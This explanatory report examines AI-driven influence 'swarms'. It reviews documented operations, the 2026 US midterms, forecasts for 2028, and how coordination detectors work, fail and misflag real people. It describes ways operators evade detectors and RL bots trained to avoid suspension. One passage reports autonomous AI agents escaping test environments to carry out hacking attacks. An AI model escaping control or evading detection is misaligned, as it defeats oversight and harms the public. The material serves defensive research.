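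A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more operations. The operators of the first probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They wrote prompts in Chinese to generate English comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, as well as comic strips on the subject. Accounts on X then posted the material with links to genuine news stories.

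These operators wanted much of what the *Science* paper predicts. In work reports they asked ChatGPT to edit, they discussed building trustworthy personas with daily lives, keeping backup accounts, and repeatedly testing topics and audiences. They also asked for code to automate logins. But people did the planning, so the published evidence supports only level 1. In the second operation, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy, a user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a discussion, and ordered comments in bulk. OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified from these operations got little or no response.

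Operations like these can still need many people. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT for help with a status report that mentioned 300 operators in a single province.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. X said that 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to its statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X*. Axios made a much stronger claim in its headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

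Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also studied the Storm-1516 stories about Ukraine's president, checked what those accounts had done. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), he searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

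OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in its June report, so the two companies were probably describing the same operation. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters at the time that the Chinese operators had joined an existing debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Linvill's findings give no reason to think the posts changed that debate.

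DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X has not explained what the other 199,800 accounts did. The 200,000 accounts could include a swarm, or they could mostly be spam. The total is also a poor guide to influence. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that an Iran-based network Meta removed had only 35 accounts but attracted thousands of followers.

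### Is one account in five a bot?

Marcus and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that estimated that roughly one in five "accounts/posts" in discussions of major events were automated. This is almost certainly a study in *Scientific Reports* by Lynnette Ng and Kathleen Carley, who used software to classify about 200 million Twitter users in discussions of seven events and labelled about 20% of the users as bots. The same figure shouldn't be used for both accounts and posts, because a fifth of the accounts could write half of the posts, or hardly any.

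The estimate is weak evidence about swarms. The bots in the study used more hashtags than people did and replied less in conversations, which seems more like older automation. The events included the 2020 US election and the pandemic, so much of the data predates ChatGPT. Bots also aren't necessarily deceptive, since some post things like earthquake warnings.

Classification errors can make bots seem more common than they are. The Odessa Journal reports that a recent study of fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X used a classifier that was 86% accurate on average and caught 83% of the fakes. If half of the test accounts were fake, the classifier would have wrongly flagged 11% of the genuine ones.

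Suppose a researcher used that classifier on 1,000 accounts, of which 50 were fake. It would catch about 42 fakes and also flag about 105 genuine accounts. The researcher would then report that 15% of the accounts were fake, three times the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. With these rates, a reading of 20% would mean that about 12.5% of the accounts were fake.

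In practice, bot detectors' error rates change. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser spent three months testing Botometer, a widely used classifier from Menczer's university, on 4,134 accounts they knew to be human or automated. Its scores varied over time and were less reliable in German than in English. They concluded that most social science studies using it would unknowingly count many people as bots and vice versa.

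The bots that classifiers miss matter most for swarms, because developers train classifiers on known examples and nobody has a confirmed swarm. Known fake accounts may also be getting harder to recognise. According to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese networks posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024 while using more images and languages. The number of active accounts stayed between about 5,000 and 11,000 on each side. The operators may be using AI to make each account more believable, but fear of suspension could also explain the drop in posting.

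### Real people posting AI's words

A campaign can avoid the problem of fake accounts by using real ones. In 2020, the Washington Post reported that an affiliate of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, was paying teenagers in Arizona to post political messages from their own accounts. Many of the posts had identical wording, which exposed the campaign. The organisation said the campaign was sincere activism by real people.

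With an LLM, the organisers could have given every teenager a different message. The October paper predicts that this kind of "cyborg propaganda" will appear before full swarms, partly because influencers, activists and ordinary citizens already have accounts with a history and an audience. GoLaxy had to work hard to imitate such accounts.

Another reason is that a campaign needs local knowledge. Schroeder and colleagues note that language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so an unsupervised persona might make mistakes that local people would notice. A local partner could correct its messages before they were posted. Moderation software is also weaker in these languages, so the people who speak them aren't necessarily safer.

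Platform rules may also favour the hybrid approach. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour is mainly about false identities, and a real person who shares a message under her own name isn't using one. She may even agree with the message. The deception would be about who organised the campaign and who wrote the posts.

In the tram campaign, the consultant could replace her forty invented residents with 200 real drivers who dislike the tram. An app would offer each driver a different draft post every morning. If the AI also tracked which arguments worked and changed the next day's drafts without asking the consultant, the planning would be at level 3, even though every account belonged to a real person.

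Schroeder and colleagues treat hybrid campaigns as the stage before full swarms, but operators might stay with the hybrid approach indefinitely. Storm-1516, for example, relied on human influencers to spread its stories about Zelenskyy. An operator who can hire people with loyal audiences may have little reason to build thousands of personas and wait months for those personas to gain strangers' trust.

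### What the missing evidence means

Kunst told WIRED in January 2026 that he was pretty sure swarms were being tested, and that researchers couldn't tell how common they were because platforms had restricted access to their data. He didn't give an example, and his claim is nearly impossible to disprove. It is compatible with the October paper, which he co-wrote, because a small test would not be a campaign at scale.

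He is right that outsiders have little evidence. In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). That count doesn't show how the accounts made decisions. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) has the same limitation. For example, one entry covers 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile and gives the language they used and the Colombian candidate they criticised. Any of these networks could have been at level 1 or level 3.

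Outside researchers used to get more data. In October 2022, Twitter gave them the posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterms. DiResta's group and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab used them to report that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. Similar data from the 200,000 accounts would at least show whether they kept up their identities and talked to people.

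AI companies can see some activity that the platforms can't, but only when an operator uses their models. OpenAI has reported that China's covert operations emphasise Chinese open models running on the operators' own computers. Such operations leave no record with OpenAI or Anthropic. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators, such as those who left an AI model's notes in the DC Weekly articles that Wack and colleagues studied.

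The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against many swarms operating than against a few. Suppose each swarm has a 10% chance of being exposed within a year. The chance that none would be exposed in that year is 59% if five are operating, but only 4% if thirty are.

This calculation assumes that each swarm's exposure is independent of the others. If all thirty used the same method to evade the same detectors, they might all stay hidden, and the lack of a confirmed case would be much weaker evidence against their existence.

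A swarm that influenced millions of people would be easier to detect than a small test, even if nobody could identify its accounts, because a sudden change in what people discussed could show up in the kind of word counts that revealed the Cartier story. That method works best for unusual claims. If a swarm spent a year making familiar complaints about electricity prices slightly more common, the counts might look much the same as if people had become more worried about their bills.

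## Will AI swarms disrupt the 2028 US presidential election?

Someone will probably try to use an AI swarm in the 2028 US presidential election, but there is little reason so far to expect it to decide who wins. The *Science* article doesn't mention 2028, and the forecast comes from press coverage. In January 2026, Kunst told WIRED that swarms might not matter much in that November's midterms but would very likely be used to disrupt the 2028 race. The Guardian reported predictions that swarms would be in use at scale by then.

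Kunst's forecast is easier to check than anything in the article, because he named an election and the first half of the forecast had a deadline within ten months. But he said "very likely" instead of giving a probability, and he didn't specify how independent the software has to be. On a loose reading, the commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas almost met the description in 2025, though in other countries.

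### Three claims in one forecast

"Swarms will disrupt the election" can mean three things, and each is harder to prove than the one before.

| Claim | What would settle it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys a swarm against the election | An operator's instructions, or an AI company's records, showing that agents changed the campaign without being told to | No confirmed case in any election, though the 2025 service came close |
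| The swarm operates at scale | Platform data on how many personas it ran and how many real people they talked to | No known case |
| The swarm changes the result | A reliable estimate of how people would have voted without it | No workable method |

Kunst predicted only that someone would deploy a swarm to disrupt the election, and such an attempt could fail. The predictions in the Guardian add that swarms would reach a large scale. Neither source predicted that a swarm would change the result, but a reader who sees "very likely" and "disrupt the 2028 presidential election" in one sentence could easily think so. To use invented numbers, if there is a 90% chance that someone deploys a swarm, a 50% chance that a deployed swarm reaches a large scale, and a 5% chance that a large one changes the result, then the chance of a changed result is only about 2%.

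One leaked archive could prove the first claim. Nothing could disprove it, because a small swarm might have gone unnoticed.

The second claim needs a definition of scale. The number of real voters who had conversations with the personas would be a better measure than the number of accounts. X's network of 200,000 accounts would pass any test based on size, but almost nobody saw the posts that Linvill traced. Only the platforms have data on those conversations.

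Nobody may ever settle the third claim. Suppose a swarm persuades 0.5% of a state's voters to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves the margin by a full percentage point, enough to have reversed the 2016 result in Michigan or Wisconsin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in vote share, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study comparing people who saw the swarm's posts with people who didn't would need this many people in each group:

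2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

The study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had 1,496 participants. Researchers would also have to choose at random who saw the posts, since otherwise the people who saw them might have differed from those who didn't from the start. A platform could do this by hiding the posts from some users, but it would then be knowingly showing the propaganda to everyone else.

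Government investigators have mostly avoided judging whether influence operations change votes. James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that too many things affect how people vote to isolate one operation's effect. US investigations have therefore concentrated on how common the operations are and how they work. Lindsay also describes "perception hacking", in which an operator spreads claims of imaginary interference to make people doubt a result. Claims that nobody can disprove are useful for this, so whoever loses in 2028 could blame a swarm whether or not there was one.

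### Feasible, but would anyone bother?

The Guardian quoted two outside experts who seem to disagree. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thought the scenario was technically feasible. Inga Trauthig, who studies propaganda technology, expected slower adoption. She said propagandists still use older tools, politicians are reluctant to hand control to AI, and voters are influenced more by what they encounter offline.

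Wooldridge and Trauthig were mostly answering different questions, so all their points can be true. Wooldridge's point is that someone could build a swarm, which is hard to dispute as of the end of 2026. Trauthig's first two points are about whether anyone would choose to build one, and her third is about whether it would work.

Her point about control is more convincing for candidates than for foreign governments. A candidate whose agents started telling the other side's supporters not to vote would have to answer for it, possibly in court. A foreign intelligence service has less to lose, and might not mind if some of its personas strayed from their assigned message, as long as they caused trouble.

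American campaigns have shown that they will pay for AI-generated content that a person approves before release. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The comparison implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, a total so small that differences in how people identified the ads may explain part of the increase. Campaigns also know what an AI-generated ad contains before anyone sees it, but they can't know in advance everything a swarm will post.

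### What happened in the 2026 midterms

People familiar with US intelligence, quoted in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), said that all three countries tried to influence the midterms and that Russia was the most aggressive. Russian operators attacked politicians who had supported Ukraine. China focused on races that mattered for US policy towards China, and Iran tried to weaken faith in the electoral system. The sources knew of no foreign attempt to attack voting equipment or change vote counts.

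The Russian campaign relied heavily on fake video. From early September, AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats appeared on X, some with the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Bloomberg found that the operators used bots to inflate view counts, as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). These bots were much cruder than the personas in the *Science* article, since they made a video look popular without holding a conversation or remembering anyone.

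Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, publicly blamed Russia for the campaign, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Their party was the target, so they had a reason to publicize it, but companies that investigate influence operations had found similar activity. In September, Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described fake accounts and manipulated media aimed at candidates in the US and Germany. Other videos used real people's names and photographs to malign two Democratic Senate candidates, according to an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

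Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, makes the boldest claim about Russian automation, writing that most Kremlin bots are now AI chatbots programmed with Kremlin narratives and that Russia creates them by the thousands. If he is right, Russia no longer needs a troll farm to answer comments. But chatbots that all argue from the same fixed list are closer to a botnet that can hold conversations than to a swarm, because they don't share what they learn or change the plan.

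Iran's best-documented operation was smaller, and its operators were more patient. They used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to an OpenAI report described in Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. About a dozen outlets published some of the material, mostly about the war in Iran, with some about US politics. Linvill said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic". When an editor accepts such an article, it benefits from the outlet's reputation, whereas an invented persona would need months to build one.

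### The Talarico video

On 20 October, two weeks before election day and a day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy's yachts.

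Jessica Brandt, who led the US intelligence community's work against foreign influence during the 2024 election, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that NewsGuard asked AI tools about a false accusation of sexual abuse against Talarico almost 24 hours after the video appeared. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated it. So did AI Overview, the summary that appears with Google's search results, and the sources it cited didn't mention the subject. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

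No reliable outlet had yet published a rebuttal, so this was a data void of the kind Alyukov and colleagues described. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited without targeting chatbots. Other Russian operators have targeted them deliberately, according to CASM Technology, a British research company whose findings Drozdiak reports. The company found that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

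Nobody knows how many voters received the false answer about Talarico. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that only 8% of US adults said they used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI Overview could have reached many more, since people see it without choosing to ask a chatbot. Some of the 850,000 views may have come from bots, since Bloomberg had reported four days earlier that Russian bots were inflating views of other videos on X.

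The video is good evidence that the harms described in the *Science* article can occur separately. Within a day, a single account and one fabricated accuser got a false claim into answers from two of the world's largest technology companies. Storm-1516 had used nearly the same accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. This fits Trauthig's view that propagandists keep using what they already know.

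### Fraud rumours without a swarm

Jared Holt's *After the Vote*, published by Open Measures on 24 November, describes how doubts about the election spread. On election day, thousands of accounts shared reports of power cuts and faulty machines and speculated that these were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting. As results came in, many of the same accounts argued that the totals were statistically implausible. Many of the posts came from well-known accounts and communities that had spread similar rumours about earlier elections.

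The rumours faded sharply after President Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the midterm results, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. He later shared posts suggesting that the vote had not been honest, but they excited few people beyond committed activists, and Holt saw no disruptive protests.

The *Science* article predicts that AI personas could wear down confidence in elections by raising small doubts. In 2026, real people raised such doubts in large numbers, but the doubts seem to have mattered less than what one politician said about them. That may be bad news for 2028. A swarm could add to the rumours, but a losing candidate who rejected the result would probably have plenty to cite without one.

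### How well did the midterm forecast hold?

Kunst's forecast for the midterms held. By early December, nobody had publicly identified a full swarm in the midterms, let alone shown that one had affected a race. The Democrats, whom the Russian videos attacked, did better than the polls had indicated. They might have done better still without the videos, but any effect was too small to stop them winning both chambers.

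The result is weak evidence about the other half of the forecast, however, because people who think swarms will never matter also expected quiet midterms. If someone who agreed with Kunst had given a 90% chance that no swarm would be identified, and a sceptic had given 98%, a reader who was undecided between them before the vote should now favour the sceptic by only 52 to 48.

The researchers at Clemson University would probably look for effects on public discussion rather than a changed result. In their interview with Jackson and Hendrix, published a month after the midterms, Linvill said that Storm-1516 had released new stories "just last week", which an operation that only wanted to influence the midterms would have had no reason to do. Linvill thinks it aims to change what people talk about. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub also published reports in 2026 on an Iranian operation that used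 X, Instagram and Bluesky and on the return of a Chinese network called Green Cicada.

If the Clemson researchers are right about the aim, a swarm could succeed in 2028 without changing any votes. It might keep a false story about a candidate in the news for a week, so that the candidate spends the week denying it.

### What has changed since January 2026?

AI agents have become more capable, which makes the forecast for 2028 more plausible. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak that operators can now easily use agents to run a whole campaign, from studying the audience to creating and distributing the content. This is close to level 3 on the October paper's scale, where the AI adapts the campaign and people supervise less. Officials and researchers feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan large campaigns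 against the midterms, but it wasn't clear that any government was doing so.

A different kind of swarm also appeared in the summer of 2026. Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic wrote that "swarms of autonomous AI agents" had escaped their test environments and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). These agents weren't posing as citizens, so they don't confirm the *Science* article's forecast, but they weaken the argument that agents need someone to direct each step of a long, complicated operation.

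AI companies have responded partly by watching for misuse. Casey Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, describes their election teams as an old approach revived to deal with deepfakes. OpenAI's discovery of the seven invented journalists shows that a company can catch an operation that uses its models. But operators can avoid that scrutiny by using open models, which will almost certainly be better by 2028.

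The US government, meanwhile, has reduced its monitoring of foreign influence, and much of that happened before the *Science* article appeared. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) gives the details:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, between January and August 2025. It then scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had directed, and gave many of the centre's duties to other offices.
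- The FBI closed the task force that investigated foreign deception and shared its findings with local officials and social media companies. The first Trump administration had set it up after the 2016 election.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect elections, lost about a third of its workforce. The losses reportedly included more than a dozen people who had monitored foreign disinformation.
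- The State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda.

The administration argued that such programmes were curtailing free speech. A White House spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and making election infrastructure more secure. Those measures may help against hacking or fraud, but they wouldn't reveal who was behind a network of fake personas.

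*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening. This also makes it harder to use what the government does find out. A state official may see a suspicious rumour without knowing who is spreading it, and an intelligence agency that knows may have no established way to tell her.

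The cuts make the lack of a confirmed swarm less reassuring. If weaker monitoring lowers each swarm's chance of exposure within a year from 10% to 5%, the chance that thirty swarms all stay hidden rises from about 4% to about 21%. That assumption may be too pessimistic, because companies and universities still expose operations, as they did throughout the midterms. But the same administration will be in office on election day in 2028. The new Democratic majorities in Congress could try to restore the lost programmes, though Trump could veto their bills.

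There is less time to rebuild than the 2028 election date suggests. Possible presidential candidates were already competing for position the day after the midterms, according to The Sumter Item's *2028 election season begins as both parties navigate midterm fallout* (2026). An operator who wants personas with long histories and real friends by autumn 2028 would also need to start early, probably with accounts that don't discuss politics.

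## Can coordinated AI accounts be detected?

Software can find groups of AI accounts that often push the same message, but it tends to miss quiet groups and wrongly flags many real people. It mostly looks for accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. The *Science* article bases its main technical defence on this idea and cites Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), whose *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* sets out a general method. Menczer worked on both papers.

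### How coordination detection works

The method has five steps:

1. The investigator guesses what a hidden organiser would have the accounts do, such as share the same links, reuse the same pictures or post at the same times. Each of these behaviours leaves a trace in the data.
2. Software connects every account to its traces. In the tram campaign, it would connect the baker's account to each news article she shared. Popular traces count for less, because thousands of unrelated people may share the same celebrity's post.
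3. The software measures how similar each pair of accounts is. Suppose the baker and the retired bus driver each shared four articles, three of them the same. Between them they shared five different articles, so one common measure gives them a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.
4. The software keeps only the most improbable similarities. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of the connections between accounts.
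5. Accounts that are still connected form clusters, and a person reads their posts to work out what they are doing.

Pacheco and colleagues usually leave out accounts with little activity, since two people who each shared one article could easily match by chance. In their study of pictures posted on Twitter about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they excluded accounts with fewer than five picture posts. Their method identified 315 of 2,945 accounts, in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

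The accounts in these clusters shared the same pictures far more often than other accounts did, but this didn't establish who had organised them or whether real people ran them. In two of the three case studies where the researchers could check, a bot detector classified most of the coordinated accounts as human, so a platform that examined accounts one at a time would have missed them.

### How AI-written text weakens the method

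Pacheco and colleagues already expected operators to reword their posts with a language model, but hoped the reworded posts would still carry the same hashtags. A current model can vary the hashtags too. If every persona uses its own words, links and posting times, few pairs of accounts have much in common, so their similarity scores look like those of ordinary users.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much this matters. They took real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, and added 5 to 20 fake channels at a time. An AI wrote the fake channels' posts. Most were ordinary comments on the news, but either one or four a day promoted an invented story. The researchers knew exactly which channels were fake, something investigators of real campaigns almost never know.

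The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 1.00 when the fakes copy one text | 0.36 to 0.53 when each rewords it |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 when the fakes post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
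| Meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 with one vague campaign post a day |

A detector that looked for shared links also worked perfectly until the fake accounts stopped posting the same link. An operator could reword posts, stagger them and drop the link with almost no effort.

Comparing meaning worked much better, even when half the fakes wrote in Russian and half in English. The scores for quiet campaigns were 0.87 and 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found only one fake on average in the easier of these two cases, and usually none in the other.

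Older detectors are still useful because many operators haven't changed their methods. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts in that conflict still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting.

To detect more careful campaigns, Marcus and colleagues would watch for patterns like those Menczer described, including accounts that change subject together and stories that spread unusually fast. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how an account behaves. If a baker's account posts about bread for a year and then switches to parking in the same week as the accounts of thirty other residents, the switch is suspicious even if no two posts are alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis would also examine an account's history and which way influence flows.

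Writing style may also reveal swarms. Posts on a social network populated only by AI agents became easier to identify as AI-written over time, according to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), perhaps because the agents reinforced one another's style. The same might happen in a swarm whose members mostly talk to each other. But the agents on that network had no reason to hide, and nobody has tested any of these signals on a confirmed swarm.

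### Tests on AI-run accounts

An account's whole output contains much more evidence of who wrote it than a single post does. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They had two AI models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users, often giving the models examples of each person's writing, and trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. They then tested the detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter accounts that includes AI-run bots caught in 2023 after posting messages that revealed they were AI.

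On single messages, the best detectors had an AUC of 0.97 on the researchers' own data but only 0.72 on the Fox8-23 dataset. Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages raised the best results to 0.99 on both. Twenty messages per account were enough for about 0.97. A persona that has to post for months to win a community's trust therefore also gives detectors more messages to score.

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may do much worse against current bots, because the bots in Fox8-23 used older models and had revealed that they were bots. Text from larger models and very short posts were harder to detect. AI writing also doesn't prove deception, since a resident who speaks little English might use a chatbot to write an honest complaint about the tram.

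*TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports even better results from combining text with behaviour:

| Test data | Accuracy | Bots caught | Flagged accounts that were bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox8-23 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| BotSim-24, a simulated botnet | 97.5% | 99.5% | 95.7% |

These figures imply that about half the accounts in each test were bots, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the real accounts in the first test and 4.5% in the second. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests are often too easy because they compare bots with randomly chosen people. A fairer test would use people who post as often as bots.

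Bots that learn to avoid detection are harder to catch. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026, *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*) studied 80 such bots among the 305 accounts on a social network built for experiments. Software controlled what the bots posted, liked and followed, and rewarded them for spreading an opinion without getting suspended. Over five days, the human participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots.

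One of the better existing detectors caught 60% of the bots, and 56% of the accounts it flagged were bots. The participants' combined reports caught 51%, and 67% of the accounts they flagged were bots. Another detector flagged every account. The paper reports that 51% of its flags were correct, but only 26% of the accounts on the network were bots, so the researchers seem to have scored the detectors on a smaller group that was about half bots. For all of these detectors, a smaller share of flags would be correct on a real platform, where bots presumably make up less of the accounts.

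After La Gatta and colleagues retrained one AI detector on accounts from the experiment, its F1 score, which combines how many bots a detector catches with how often its flags are right, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. But a platform could do this only after identifying some of the accounts in a new campaign.

### Why most flagged accounts could be real people

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, and 10,000 of them (1%) belong to a swarm. A detector catches 95% of the swarm accounts and wrongly flags 2% of real users. It therefore flags 9,500 swarm accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 real users, so only 32% of the 29,300 flagged accounts belong to the swarm.

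At the error rates implied by the *TRACE-Bot* results, about 36% of flagged accounts would actually be bots using the Fox8-23 figures, and about 18% using the BotSim-24 figures. A detector that is right about 98% of the time in a test can therefore be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a platform where bots are rare.

The share depends heavily on how rarely the detector flags real users:

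| Real users wrongly flagged | Number of people | Share of flagged accounts in the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,800 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 66% |
| 0.05% | 495 | 95% |

Detection also depends on the size of the swarm. If the swarm made up only 0.1% of the accounts, the original detector would be right about fewer than 5% of the accounts it flagged.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If the platform ran the 29,300 accounts through another detector with the same error rates, about 9,000 swarm accounts and 400 real users would remain, so 96% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the first flags people for posting at the same time and the second flags them for writing similar things, both could wrongly flag neighbours who are complaining about the same power cut.

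### Real protests look coordinated too

Protesters are especially likely to have this problem because they often do coordinate. They agree on a hashtag, share the same photograph and post in a burst when police arrive. Online trends can produce similar bursts without any organiser (*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, 2026).

Suppose 5,000 of the platform's real users join a protest and the detector flags 60% of them. Those 3,000 people would account for 15% of all false alarms, although protesters are only 0.5% of real users. The detector's average false-alarm rate could still be 2%, so a platform that published only the average would hide the much higher rate among protesters.

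When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their best detector to catch 80% of the fake Telegram channels in the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, it also wrongly flagged about 17% of real channels. It flagged 27% of real channels aligned with Iran and 30% of those offering alternative views of geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups had only a few channels, so the exact rates are uncertain. The detector was most likely to wrongly flag channels that repeated the same sources as one another, as many political movements do.

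Even a perfect measure of coordination wouldn't show which coordinated groups are innocent. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have been much better at finding coordination than at telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. For example, the largest cluster Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterms was 404 accounts using an app called Backfire Trump, which posted a message to the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The users may have sincerely supported gun control, but their posts came from one source.

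A successful swarm could cause a detector to flag more honest accounts. In a simulated version of the Telegram network, some honest channels picked up the campaign's story and repeated it in their own words, and the detector then flagged several of them as part of the campaign. In the tram debate, a real shopkeeper who heard about parking from the invented baker and started complaining about it herself would look more like one of the forty personas.

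Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from a swarm. They also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate such activity. If a platform relaxes its detector to avoid flagging real protesters, it also makes these swarms harder to detect.

### Constant monitoring and public audits

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to continuously monitor live activity for improbable coordination. Marcus and colleagues criticize platforms for tending to wait until a campaign has spread and then removing thousands of accounts at once. Earlier detection might stop personas before they had connected with many users, but it would have to rely on fewer posts.

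The Science paper argues that voluntary promises may not be enough, partly because users can't easily tell which platforms are full of bots. It suggests enforcing the rules by barring platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets. It also warns that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, which is one reason it calls for the monitoring to be open to audit.

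The nearest existing model is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and submit to independent audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the resulting documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) write that the auditors have mostly checked procedures. X received the only critical audit in the first round and then changed auditors.

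An audit of swarm detection would need to measure the detector's errors. The auditor could add fake accounts to a copy of the platform's data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram, and publish how many the detector caught and how many real people it flagged in each political group. But if the auditor published too much about how the detector worked, swarm operators could use the report to evade detection.

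### AI shields

An "AI shield" would be an optional tool that scores the posts in a user's feed for signs of a swarm. It could label suspicious posts, explain why, and let the user hide them or move them down. Schroeder and colleagues suggest calculating the scores locally, which would protect users' privacy.

An unreliable detector is better used for shields, which label suspected accounts, than for automatic bans, because a wrong label does less damage than a wrong suspension. Trokhymovych and colleagues also say that nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans. But if two-thirds of the labelled accounts belong to real people, users may learn to ignore the labels or stop trusting people who did nothing wrong.

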